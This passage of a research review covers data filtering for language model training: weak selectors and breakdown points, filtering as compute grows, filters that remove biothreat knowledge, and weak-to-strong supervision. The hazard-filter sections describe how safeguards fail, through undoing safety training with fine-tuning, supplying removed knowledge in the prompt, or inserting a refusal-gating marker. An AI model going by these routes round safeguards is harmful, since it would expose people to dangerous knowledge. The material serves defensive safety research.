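They prove that a simple two-class learner with unlimited data becomes perfectly accurate below the breakdown point. Above it, the learner gets every answer wrong, because most of its training labels are reversed. The weak checker in the table has the same error rates as the selector in the opening example, where 80% of the pool was useless. That selector chose 160 useful and 160 useless documents, which put it exactly at its breakdown point. If the useless documents all taught the opposite of the useful ones, the learner would gain nothing. Bad web pages are more often irrelevant than opposed to the good ones, so a text filter can tolerate a worse mix.

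With limited data the change is gradual, and a weak checker's errors can matter more as the training set grows. In some simulations with a checker that was wrong about 8% of the time, the learner did best with about 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more.

#### A checker that misses half the mistakes

Feng and colleagues next trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values only about 20% of the time. A new model trained on up to 10 million of its unchecked answers was even less accurate, but accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect checker selected the answers.

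Another experiment used checkers that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model began to beat the original at a breakdown point of about 65%, where the checker still kept about 54% of the wrong answers. The theory's threshold is only a rough guide here, since about 80% of the original model's answers were wrong.

The original model could often produce a better answer than the one it ranked first. At least one of its top 50 answers was within 1% for 60.4% of the problems, but choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity under the same model succeeded for only 19.2%.

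#### A better writer that was a worse judge

The last experiment used 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of them, then had it summarise all the articles. They selected from the model's summaries in several ways and trained new Llama-2 models on the selected ones. They measured quality by how many words a summary shared with the professional one.

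Llama-2 selected better training data from its own summaries than a fine-tuned Llama-3 did, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries. A model trained on Llama-2's selections beat the model that had written the summaries, while Llama-3's selections were about as useful as random ones. The breakdown points measured for the two selectors predicted this result. The researchers suggest that self-selection favours summaries that are easy to learn, and that Llama-3's judgements were less closely related to text written by Llama-2.

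This result, like those for the image filters that Fang and colleagues tested, shows that being better at a task does not always make a model better at selecting data for it. It also favours matching the selector to the learner, as Superfiltering did, so it is poor evidence for using a small selector from another family. The best selector had access to the professional summaries. At a selection rate of 12.5%, the model trained on its choices beat one trained on all the professional summaries.

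The model could improve by selecting its own training data because the new articles contained information that its original training set lacked. By choosing among its summaries of different articles, it also chose which articles to train on. In the eigenvalue experiment, where the model chose among several answers to the same problem, its own choices brought no improvement.

### When a weak selector is not good enough

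The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes that the selector's mistakes are spread evenly across different kinds of document. Suppose 160 of the 200 useful documents are prose and 40 are code. A selector that loses 20% of each kind keeps 128 prose documents and 32 code documents, for a total of 160. A selector that keeps all the prose and none of the code also keeps 160, but a model trained on its selection won't learn to program.

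*Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering* explicitly assumes, in one version of its theory, that the selector's mistakes among good items don't depend on their content. Real selectors often violate this assumption. Ankner and colleagues' perplexity filter removed most of the code from the Pile, and quality classifiers can favour a formal style. Sorscher and colleagues found that every scoring method they tested on ImageNet worsened class imbalance, so they had to reserve places for the smaller classes.

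Strict selection is more likely to remove some kinds of examples more than others. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports that most score-based methods do worse than random selection when they keep about 30% of the data or less, because the selected examples no longer resemble the original mix. In a simple model from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a learner answers a question from the most similar training examples, so a filter that removes 99% of the pool may remove every relevant example.

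A selector also fails if it can't detect the property that matters, as when fastText gives correct and faulty proofs similar scores. It might keep 80% of both kinds, so α is 0.2, β is 0.8 and their sum is 1. This selector is no better than random choice at telling correct proofs from faulty ones, however well it separates mathematics from advertising. The learner then gets more proofs, but the same share of them is faulty.

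Sometimes no selector can identify which examples matter. Inane and colleagues construct classification problems with many rare cases, only some of which appear in the test. Less than a third of the training data would be enough to answer the test questions, but almost nothing in the data indicates which rare cases to keep. To choose reliably, a selector would need a validation set much larger than the training set, and extra computing power wouldn't help. The problems are artificial, and the guaranteed loss is only about one extra error in 74,000 test cases when a fifth of the data is kept and there is no validation set. The result shows that a good subset can exist but be impossible to find, though not how often this happens with real text.

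Finally, the pool has to be large enough that the selector can discard some useful documents without harm. In the opening example, losing 40 useful documents did no harm if the learner trained on only 320 documents. A learner that trains on 1,000 could go through the whole pool once, which contains 200 useful documents, or through the selected set about three times, which contains only 160. Ankner and colleagues found that with small pools, the extra repetition can cancel the benefit of selection. Larger learners usually train on more text, so they need a larger pool to avoid this problem.

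## What filtering does to capability as compute grows

In the experiments so far, a learner with a fixed training budget often did better when trained on selected text than on a random sample. Selection may only save compute, in which case the learner could reach the same performance by training longer on the unfiltered pool. Or it may let the learner perform better than it could with any amount of training on the unfiltered pool.

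Most of the evidence is about how much compute filtering saves. In Ankner and colleagues' experiments, models trained on filtered data matched the unfiltered baseline in fewer steps, but the researchers did not keep training the baseline to see where its performance would level off. The gain from filtering also shrank in their longer runs.

### The best achievable loss

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, released in May 2026, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto set out to measure the ceiling directly. They define the best achievable loss of a dataset D as

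L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

where M is the learner's number of parameters and N is its number of training steps. A filter raises the ceiling only if L* is lower for the filtered text than for the pool it came from. Nobody can try every combination of M and N, so they increased both until the loss levelled off or their compute ran out.

The researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl text from before 2023. They then made five filtered versions of the sample.

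| Version | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | pages that a fastText language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | pages that pass all three filters and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass duplicate removal and a fastText quality classifier | 2.1% |

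Only DCLM-Baseline uses a learned quality classifier. Mohri and colleagues trained models with between 15M and 7B parameters. For each model, they tuned the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and makes repeated text less harmful. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which consists of text written by a language model.

Across all the runs, the unfiltered sample went from the worst of the six datasets at low compute to the best at high compute. With a 15M learner, it seemed unlikely ever to overtake the four looser filters, even with a training budget of 100 billion tokens, about 150 passes. From 330M parameters up, it eventually beat all five filtered versions, and larger learners reached that point in fewer steps. Its loss was lowest, at 3.37, with a 1B learner, and had not clearly levelled off as the learners grew.

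DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. With enough training, a large enough model still performed better when trained on the unfiltered sample or the more loosely filtered versions than on DCLM-Baseline.

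Loss can also be a misleading measure of a filter, as Ankner and colleagues' results showed. All three evaluation texts are much cleaner than raw web pages, which should favour the filtered versions. Three question-answering tests showed roughly the same pattern as the loss, but with much more noise.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then made the pool worse. In one experiment, they added documents of random strings built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. In another, they shuffled the words in real web pages from outside the sample and added up to eight times as much of this text as the sample contained.

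The 15M-parameter model did worse with any amount of either kind of junk. At 330M parameters, models trained with shuffled pages overtook the one trained only on the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens, except at the largest amount of shuffled pages. Random strings mostly did slight harm, which shrank as the models grew, and a small amount helped a little. Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffled pages help because they keep related words together. For example, a scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still links France with Paris.

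The shuffled pages did have one lasting drawback. They worsened predictions of a document's first token, because nothing before that token shows whether the document is shuffled. A mixture with twice as much shuffled text as original text lost its advantage when loss was measured on the first token alone.

### Why size matters, and when filtering still helps

To explain why larger learners cope better, Mohri and colleagues analyse a model that multiplies its input by a matrix of limited rank. The rank, r, is the number of independent patterns the matrix can hold. The data comes from several tasks, and the input always reveals which task it belongs to. If the patterns have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

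error = noise + the sum of σⱼ² for every pattern after the first r

Suppose junk text contains a pattern of strength 3 and good text contains an independent pattern of strength 2. A model of rank 1 trained on both learns the stronger junk pattern and misses the good one, which leaves an error of 4. Filtering out the junk lets the model learn the good pattern instead. A model of rank 2 learns both patterns, so filtering no longer helps. This analysis assumes unlimited data, so it explains why junk stops doing harm but not why large models gain from it.

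Text that gives wrong answers is a different problem, because a larger model only learns the errors better. In a second simplified model, the learner answers a question by a weighted vote of similar training examples. Let p be the share of the vote for the correct answer. With α (good examples discarded) and β (bad ones kept) as before, filtering reduces the loss by

−log [p + (1 − p) × β / (1 − α)]

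Filtering reduces the loss when α + β < 1, which is the minimum requirement for any selector. If α and β are both 20%, the loss falls by 0.47 when half of the vote is correct, but by only 0.04 when 95% is correct.

Mohri and colleagues think raw web text is closer to the second case. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge each page. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Most pages did neither. The check was brief and relied on questions with rare keywords, so the web could still be mostly wrong on some subjects.

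### From a small sample to the whole crawl

Because 670 million tokens is a tiny sample, Mohri and colleagues also tested larger ones, comparing unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. With a 1B model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. A sample 15 times larger therefore took roughly 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while with an 80M model, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

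They extended this trend to all 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the pool. Both predicted that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. The largest known training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, or 2,000 times less. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, still ten times too few, so they expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

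The two estimates agree on compute but describe very different training runs. At six operations per parameter per token, four passes over the pool would imply a model of about 170 trillion parameters, while 600 tokens per parameter would imply about 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes. Each estimate rests on at most five points, one per model size, and some of those come from extending loss curves beyond the end of training. The projection then extends to a pool 24,000 times larger and roughly a billion times more compute. The prediction that a crossing point rises steeply with pool size is better supported than the figure of 10³⁰.

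The whole crawl also contains a higher proportion of duplicates than a small sample, so it offers less new text than its size suggests, and newer crawls contain more AI-generated pages. Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. They note that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might need more carefully chosen data. *InfoLaw* (2026) finds that conventional formulas for predicting loss from compute work well on text without repetition but become unreliable when the data is filtered and repeated.

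### How strict a filter should be

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues had already argued that the right filtering threshold depends on compute. They worked with CLIP models and a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. Their filter followed the recipe behind LAION, a public image dataset, and kept the 10% of pairs whose image and caption matched best.

When the learner processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, filtering raised its average accuracy on 18 tests by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million, training on the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then, a learner training only on the filtered set had seen every pair about 35 times. With a similar filter, keeping the top 10 to 20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst when the learner processed the fewest pairs. At 640 million pairs processed, the order reversed.

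Goyal and colleagues describe the loss of value with a half-life. At any point in training, the benefit of an example is proportional to a number b, which shrinks each time the learner sees that example again:

b after k earlier viewings = b at first viewing × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of viewings that halves a pair's value. Suppose a good pair starts with a value of 0.2, a mediocre one with 0.1, and τ is 4. On its fifth viewing, the good pair is worth as much as the mediocre one on its first. A developer with enough compute to reach that stage should loosen the filter. Image models are commonly trained for 30 or 40 passes over their data, but language models rarely for more than three or four, so this effect may matter less for text at present.

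Text experiments do not always show that the best threshold loosens as compute grows. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the learner's size, the length of training and the strictness of a quality classifier, and found no clear trend in the best threshold once they allowed for noise. They were filtering a very large crawl, so their learners may not have repeated text often enough for scarcity to matter.

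### Repeating good text

A developer who runs out of filtered text can loosen the filter or train on the same text again. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that ten passes over the filtered DCLM-Baseline dataset produced better models than one pass over a RefinedWeb dataset ten times larger. This held at several compute budgets, with the same total amount of training on each dataset.

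The result depended on increasing the weight decay. A 12.6B-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens of fresh DCLM-Baseline text had a normalised average score of 0.550 on 22 tests. When trained for ten passes over a tenth as much text, it scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with the weight decay doubled. Repetition therefore still lowered the score, but by less than better text raised it.

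This result is compatible with *A Bitter Lesson*. Fang and colleagues compared datasets at fixed budgets, whereas Mohri and colleagues kept increasing compute to find the ceiling. The larger dataset in the repetition experiment was also RefinedWeb, which already excludes most of the raw crawl. Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, with a few passes over RefinedWeb beating very heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline.

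A selector's scores can also determine how often each document appears. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues filled a 138-billion-token budget from a collection with many duplicates. A 7B learner averaged 34.1 when trained on a sample that kept the natural pattern of duplicates. Repeating each distinct document about three times raised the average to 40.4, and repeating the best documents up to five times and weaker ones less often raised it to 41.2. Most of the improvement came from controlling duplicates, and the quality scores added a little more.

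*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) later tested mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and raw DCLM-Pool text. Increasing the share of raw text made results consistently worse. But training once on unfiltered text was better than repeating strictly filtered text, and a moderate filter with some repetition was probably better than either. In the same experiments, repetition hurt mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones, so the strict filter and many passes in Mohri and colleagues' experiments could work less well for mixture-of-experts models.

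### Too much filtering without any shortage

Strict filtering can also make models worse when text is plentiful. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) trained 1.3B-parameter models on 40-gigabyte sets of web text, starting with more raw text when the filter was stricter so that every model had the same amount of data and the same number of training steps. The filter was a fastText classifier that favoured pages resembling those in OpenWebText2 and discarded between 41% and 93% of the raw text.

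Average accuracy on 13 tests rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. A very strict filter keeps only pages that closely resemble the classifier's good examples, while a loose one also keeps pages that may be decent in other ways.

To test this, Gao measured the share of selected pages that resembled books. It stayed about level until the filter had discarded roughly 60% of the crawl, then fell sharply. Pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Books are presumably not low-quality text, so the classifier was discarding good text because of its type rather than its quality. More compute would not restore this text, so a narrow filter can lower the highest capability a model can reach, even if the filtered set is large enough to avoid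 repetition.

### Filters that remove a capability

Some developers discard text to keep a model from learning what it contains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. It focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Safety training applied after pretraining is easy to undo in such models, often with a few hundred steps of further training.

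Their full filter has two stages. A 70B Llama model first compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 relevant papers. Any document containing at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, ModernBERT, which decided whether to discard it. Over 90% of documents never reached the classifier, which kept its compute to an estimated 0.83% of what training the learner required.

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9B models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of the set used in the final stage. In the other version, the classifier reviewed flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed from that set to 4.96%.

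The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers to biothreat questions one at a time. They showed no visible loss on general tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biothreats, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is still a modest amount of training for a determined attacker, although good training text on the subject might be hard to obtain.

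Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge if the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models answered well. A method that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text prevented this, but no combination of defences tested held up when the model was both trained further and given such passages. Filtering also seems less effective against general tendencies such as toxicity, which the researchers suspect don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents.

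The effect of this kind of filter grows with compute. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61M to 1.8B parameters. At the largest size, removing whole documents left a model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. Removing individual medical tokens instead left it as poor as one trained with over 7,000 times less. Both factors were lower for smaller models.

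These results fit the findings on quality filters. Discarded text contains information, and larger models are better at using it. As compute grows, discarding text therefore reduces capability more, which hurts a developer who wants the most capable model but helps one who wants to withhold a subject. It is less clear whether the trend extends to other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) investigates this question for models trained on protein sequences, where developers have already excluded viral data from some releases.

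### Why a missed document matters more

Suppose a pool of one million documents includes 1,000 that explain something dangerous, and a filter removes 95% of them. The 50 that remain may be enough to teach a model the subject. Rathi and Radford cite evidence that models which learn efficiently can pick up a capability from just a few mislabelled examples. The same removal rate would be excellent for a quality filter, because the few bad pages left would take up hardly any training time.

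A hazard filter therefore has to catch almost all dangerous text, even if it discards far more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much for this reason. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could be very effective if they lowered its threshold to flag more text and the learner had enough pretraining compute. Filtering this aggressively also removes harmless text on neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary biology, though removing tokens instead of whole documents limits the loss.

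Filtering can also remove knowledge that people should have. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress unwanted facts or viewpoints, and that filtering a public dataset can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Developers may still filter by categories much broader than individual harms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from a new model's training data, but leaves filters for individual harms to the future.

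*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the hazardous text in the training data and training the model to use that knowledge only after a special marker, which the company running the model controls. Without the marker, the model refuses. This preserves the knowledge for approved uses, but anyone who gets around the marker can reach it. That is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it can insert the marker.

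## Whether this is weak-to-strong generalization applied to capability

Several papers use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for choosing a large model's training data with a small model. The term comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If data selection is the same phenomenon, every successful filter is also evidence about such supervision.

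### The original experiment

Developers commonly align a model by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. This stops working when people can't tell which answer is better, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by analogy. They put a small model in the place of the human supervisor and a large one in the place of the superhuman system. Their procedure has three steps:

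1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task. Its test score is the weak performance. Then use it to label a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, called the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Its test score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test score is the strong ceiling.

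The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In one of the smaller experiments, AlexNet, an image network from 2012, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A classifier built on a much better network reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. The student therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or about 42%.

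The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with up to ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | a confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
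| Chess puzzles | close to zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases when supervisor and student were closer in size | passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | about 10% | first training on the responses without the preferences, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The confidence term rewards the student for keeping to its own confident predictions when a label contradicts them.

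Burns and colleagues expected some success because a large pretrained model probably already represents what a task requires, so the supervisor only has to draw out that ability. They also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models trained on human text may imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated the mistakes of small models. The students' pretraining data also probably included versions of many of the tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any training text.

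### Progress since 2023

Later methods have recovered more of the gap without closing it. Students still learn their supervisors' mistakes, and *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) proposes training in two stages to address this. Results also vary greatly from task to task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2 supervised a 14B Qwen model. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered 46% of the gap on a set of science questions but only 4% on BoolQ. With the confidence term, the BoolQ figure was −11%, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor. The paper's own method recovered 15%.

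In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained students on eight kinds of task at once, from school mathematics to planning. The students again outperformed their supervisors on average. But when Zhou and colleagues had a student relabel the data and trained a second version on those labels, the second version was worse than the first.

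### The claim in five premises

Weak data selection is weak-to-strong generalization applied to capability if all of the following are true:

1. The selector is weaker than the learner.
2. The selector's judgement supplies the learner's supervision.
3. The learner ends up better than the selector.
4. The learner does better than it would with randomly chosen data.
5. The same mechanism produces the improvement in both cases.

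Li and colleagues come close to making this claim when they write that the work of Burns and colleagues "shares a similar spirit" with Superfiltering. In the same passage, they inaccurately describe that work as using ChatGPT to generate data for GPT-4, although their related work section correctly mentions training on a weaker model's labels. In both descriptions, the weak model supplies the answers that the strong model learns to give, which GPT-2 does not do in Superfiltering.

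The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) offers better support. It defines the weak-to-strong problem as using smaller models to improve the training of larger ones, and its section on the subject includes data selection by a small model. But it introduces selection as one of several "other methods", and its diagram applies the label "weak-to-strong generalization" only to training a large model on a small one's outputs and training it to match the small one's predictions. The definition is also broad enough to include proxy runs, in which developers use small models to improve the training of a large one.

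The survey *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) lists the weak-to-strong paradigm, pretraining data selection and instruction-tuning data selection as separate ways small models curate data.

### Selectors that borrow a strong model's judgement

GPT-2 is clearly weaker than the LLaMA2 models it selected data for. In *ResoFilter* (2024), a method for filtering synthetic data, a 2B Gemma model selected data for a 9B one, and Llama2-7B selected data for Llama2-70B. The larger models' relative gains were comparable to the smaller models'. The paper attributes this to the method detecting the quality of the data itself, which would make the selected data useful to models of different sizes.

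An objection is that many small selectors are weak only in size. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on a 70B model's ratings, and Kong and colleagues found that the grader's strength mattered far more than the classifier's size. When such a classifier selects data for a 7B learner, the judgement comes from a model ten times the learner's size. The classifier takes little compute to run, but the supervision is strong, so its success is no evidence that weak judges can supervise strong learners.

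The objection doesn't apply to GPT-2 in Superfiltering or to the perplexity filter of Ankner and colleagues, because neither selector was trained on a stronger model's ratings. The claim therefore has to rest on selectors like these.

### Where the supervision comes from

Replacing the weak model with a coin flip shows how selecting data differs from labelling it. If coin flips decide the labels for yes-or-no questions, the labels contain no information about the answers, and the student learns nothing useful from them. A student trained on documents selected by coin flips still learns a great deal, because it gets a random sample of real text. In Superfiltering, a model trained on a random 5% of Alpaca did nearly as well as one trained on all of it, so almost everything the student gained was available without any judgement from a selector.

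The clearest example comes from Li and colleagues, who used GPT-2 to filter responses written by GPT-4. The LLaMA2 learners were trained to reproduce the answers of GPT-4, a much stronger model than they were, and GPT-2 only decided which answers to include. The supervision would be weak in the original experiment's sense only if GPT-2 had written the answers.

Defenders of the claim can reply that choosing data is a form of supervision because it affects how the learner turns out. For example, when GPT-2 selected 5% of Alpaca by perplexity alone, the resulting model did far worse than one trained on a random 5%. This reply works if "supervision" means any influence on training, but in the original experiment it meant supplying the answers, which a selector doesn't do.

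Burns and colleagues make a similar distinction. In an appendix, they graded the difficulty of training examples by the smallest model that consistently answered them correctly, then trained students only on examples up to a certain difficulty. All the labels were correct, and all the training sets were the same size. The small models' abilities determined which examples the students saw, much as a selector's scores do, but did not affect the labels.

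Accuracy generally rose as the researchers admitted harder examples, up to the least restrictive set, which was a random sample of the whole pool. Training only on examples that small models could handle was therefore usually worse than training on a random sample, though large students trained on easy examples often did well. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles did well on the test set overall, but on the hardest puzzles they were no better than before training.

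Burns and colleagues describe a related experiment, which used GPT-4 to judge difficulty, as a "classic covariate shift problem", meaning that the mix of questions changes while the right answer to each stays the same. They say their main setup focuses more on "concept shift and noisy labels", where the answers themselves can be wrong. Data filtering is mostly a case of covariate shift.

### Surpassing a model that gives no answers

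In the original experiment, the student's outperforming its supervisor is surprising because training pushes it to copy the supervisor's labels. With unlimited data, perfect copying would reduce the performance gap recovered to zero. Data selection doesn't push the learner towards the selector's level. LLaMA2-7B was a better language model than GPT-2 before GPT-2 selected any data, and training on a random sample would not have changed that.

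When applied to a selector, the original measure includes gains that random data also produces. In *InstructDiff*, a 7B learner averaged 25.80 on mathematics tests with random data, 28.4 with a 0.5B model's selection and 31.63 with its own. If the 0.5B model itself scored 5, an invented figure, and self-selection is the ceiling, weak selection would recover (28.4 − 5) / (31.63 − 5), or 88% of the gap. Random selection, which involves no supervisor, would recover 78%.

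One could instead ask whether the learner surpasses the selector at selecting data. In Superfiltering, LLaMA2-7B's own selections gave better results than GPT-2's. But LLaMA2-7B made them before it had trained on any data GPT-2 had selected, so weak supervision can't explain why they were better.

CoLoR-Filter gives the claim more support, because its learner predicted books better than the book-trained selector did. This shows that a learner can outperform its selector, but the two models were the same size, so whether a weak selector can improve a stronger learner remains untested here.

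### How much a weak selector recovers

The comparison that matters for data selection is with random data. A suitable measure, original to this report, is the selector gap recovered:

selector gap recovered = (weak selection − random baseline) / (self-selection − random baseline)

It is the share of the benefit of self-selection that a weak selector provides. The figures below are winning scores for Alpaca and average test scores for mathematics.

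| Learner and data | Selector | Selection rate | Random | Weak selection | Self-selection | Selector gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, Alpaca | GPT-2, 124M | 5% | 0.936 | 1.133 | 1.303 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Alpaca | GPT-2, 124M | 10% | 0.968 | 1.101 | 1.330 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Alpaca | GPT-2, 124M | 15% | 0.977 | 1.193 | 1.294 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen, 0.5B | 10% | 25.80 | 28.4 | 31.63 | 0.45 |
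| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen, 1.5B | 10% | 25.80 | 27.6 | 31.63 | 0.31 |

Weak selectors recovered between about a third and two thirds of the benefit in these experiments. In Superfiltering, all four small selectors recovered between 0.46 and 0.54 of it when averaged over the three selection rates, so their size made little difference.

These ratios are rough. With only 218 test instructions, chance can easily shift a winning score by 0.06, which is enough to change the ratio by about 0.17. *InstructDiff* also reports a lower self-selection score for mathematics, 27.93. With that score, the 0.5B selector would recover 1.22 times the gap and the 1.5B selector 0.85 times.

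The selector gap recovered can exceed 1 because another model may choose better data for the learner than the learner does, so self-selection isn't a true ceiling. The original measure uses correct labels as its ceiling, which is much firmer, and the supervisor's own score as its floor. The selector gap recovered doesn't use the selector's score at the task. A value of 0.5 on one measure is therefore not comparable with 0.5 on the other.

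The ratio is also meaningless when self-selection fails. On the medical questions in *InstructDiff*, IFD and Superfiltering both did worse than random selection, yet the formula gives 3.9 for Superfiltering.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* found a smaller drop in performance from using a weaker selector. It used models of 125M to 760M parameters to estimate how each training example affects a model's predictions, then selected text for a 760M learner. On a reading test and a word-prediction test, every selector gave a large improvement over random data. The improvement began to shrink only when the selector had a quarter of the learner's training compute. The compute gap between GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B is much larger, and this method also selects data for specific tests, which Superfiltering doesn't.

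Selection often beats random choice when the training budget is fixed, but this depends on the scoring criterion. The advantage may also disappear as compute grows, because Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models eventually did better on unfiltered text. Even where selection beats random choice, that result doesn't show why selection works.

### Two explanations for two results

Theories of weak-to-strong generalization explain how a student avoids learning its supervisor's mistakes. One group of these theories, reviewed in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), attributes the student's gain over its supervisor to its inability to fit those mistakes. The paper's own theory considers images with easy and hard signals. In a picture of a dog, for example, the face might be easy to recognise and the tail hard.

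In their model, the weak supervisor can learn to identify dogs by their faces but can only guess when a picture shows just a tail. Many pictures show both, and the supervisor labels most of those correctly because of the face. A stronger student can learn from these pictures that tails also indicate dogs, and then classify the tail-only pictures that its supervisor gets wrong half the time. This requires enough pictures that show both a face and a tail.

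The effect of wrong labels also depends on the amount of data. With relatively little data, the student memorises the wrong labels, which does no harm as long as the dataset isn't too small. With plenty of data, it learns the right pattern early in training, while its predictions still differ from many of the labels. If training continues until the student fits every label, its accuracy falls back to about the supervisor's level. These proofs and experiments concern small image-style networks, so they are only a guide to what happens in language models.

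A learner trained on selected text improves because the selector gives it a more useful mix of text for the same amount of training, and it has no wrong labels from the selector to overcome. Agreement between the models also has the opposite effect from the one it has in weak-to-strong generalization. A student that agrees with its weak supervisor on every answer has only the supervisor's accuracy and recovers none of the gap, whereas if a small selector agrees with the learner on every ranking, it selects exactly what the learner would have selected, and the selector gap recovered is 1.

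The evidence fits this contrast. In the original experiment, larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' mistakes, and the confidence term helped mainly by reducing that agreement further. For selection, *Small-to-Large Generalization* attributes its results to small models behaving enough like the large one. Li and colleagues likewise base Superfiltering on the similarity between small and large models' rankings. But closer agreement doesn't guarantee better results. GPT-Neo's choices overlapped with LLaMA2-7B's more than GPT-2's did, yet the two recovered about the same share of the gap on average.

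Data selection and weak-to-strong generalization are still similar in that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. The student easily overcame random mistakes, but it quickly learned mistakes that followed a simple rule, such as being wrong on the longest questions. Similarly, a selector that randomly discards a fifth of the good documents does little harm, while one that discards all the code does a lot. But this similarity is too general to establish a common mechanism, because systematic errors are worse than random ones in most kinds of measurement.

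The history of the practice supports the same conclusion. Researchers were filtering text with small n-gram models in the 1990s, and they attributed the benefit to the match between the selected text and the target. They didn't need a theory of how a student overcomes its teacher's errors, and most filters in use today can also be explained without one.

### Weak models that choose among weak labels

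Some recent methods combine selection and labelling. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a weak model learns from human judgements to score responses, then labels the higher-scoring response in each new pair as the better one. A larger difference between the two scores indicates greater confidence.

The researchers trained strong models on only the 30% of pairs about which the weak model was most confident. This worked better than training on all of the weak model's labels or on human labels for every pair. The comparison with human labels varies both the labels and the choice of examples, so part of the gain may come from leaving out pairs on which people disagree. The results are from single runs, and another model judged the responses.

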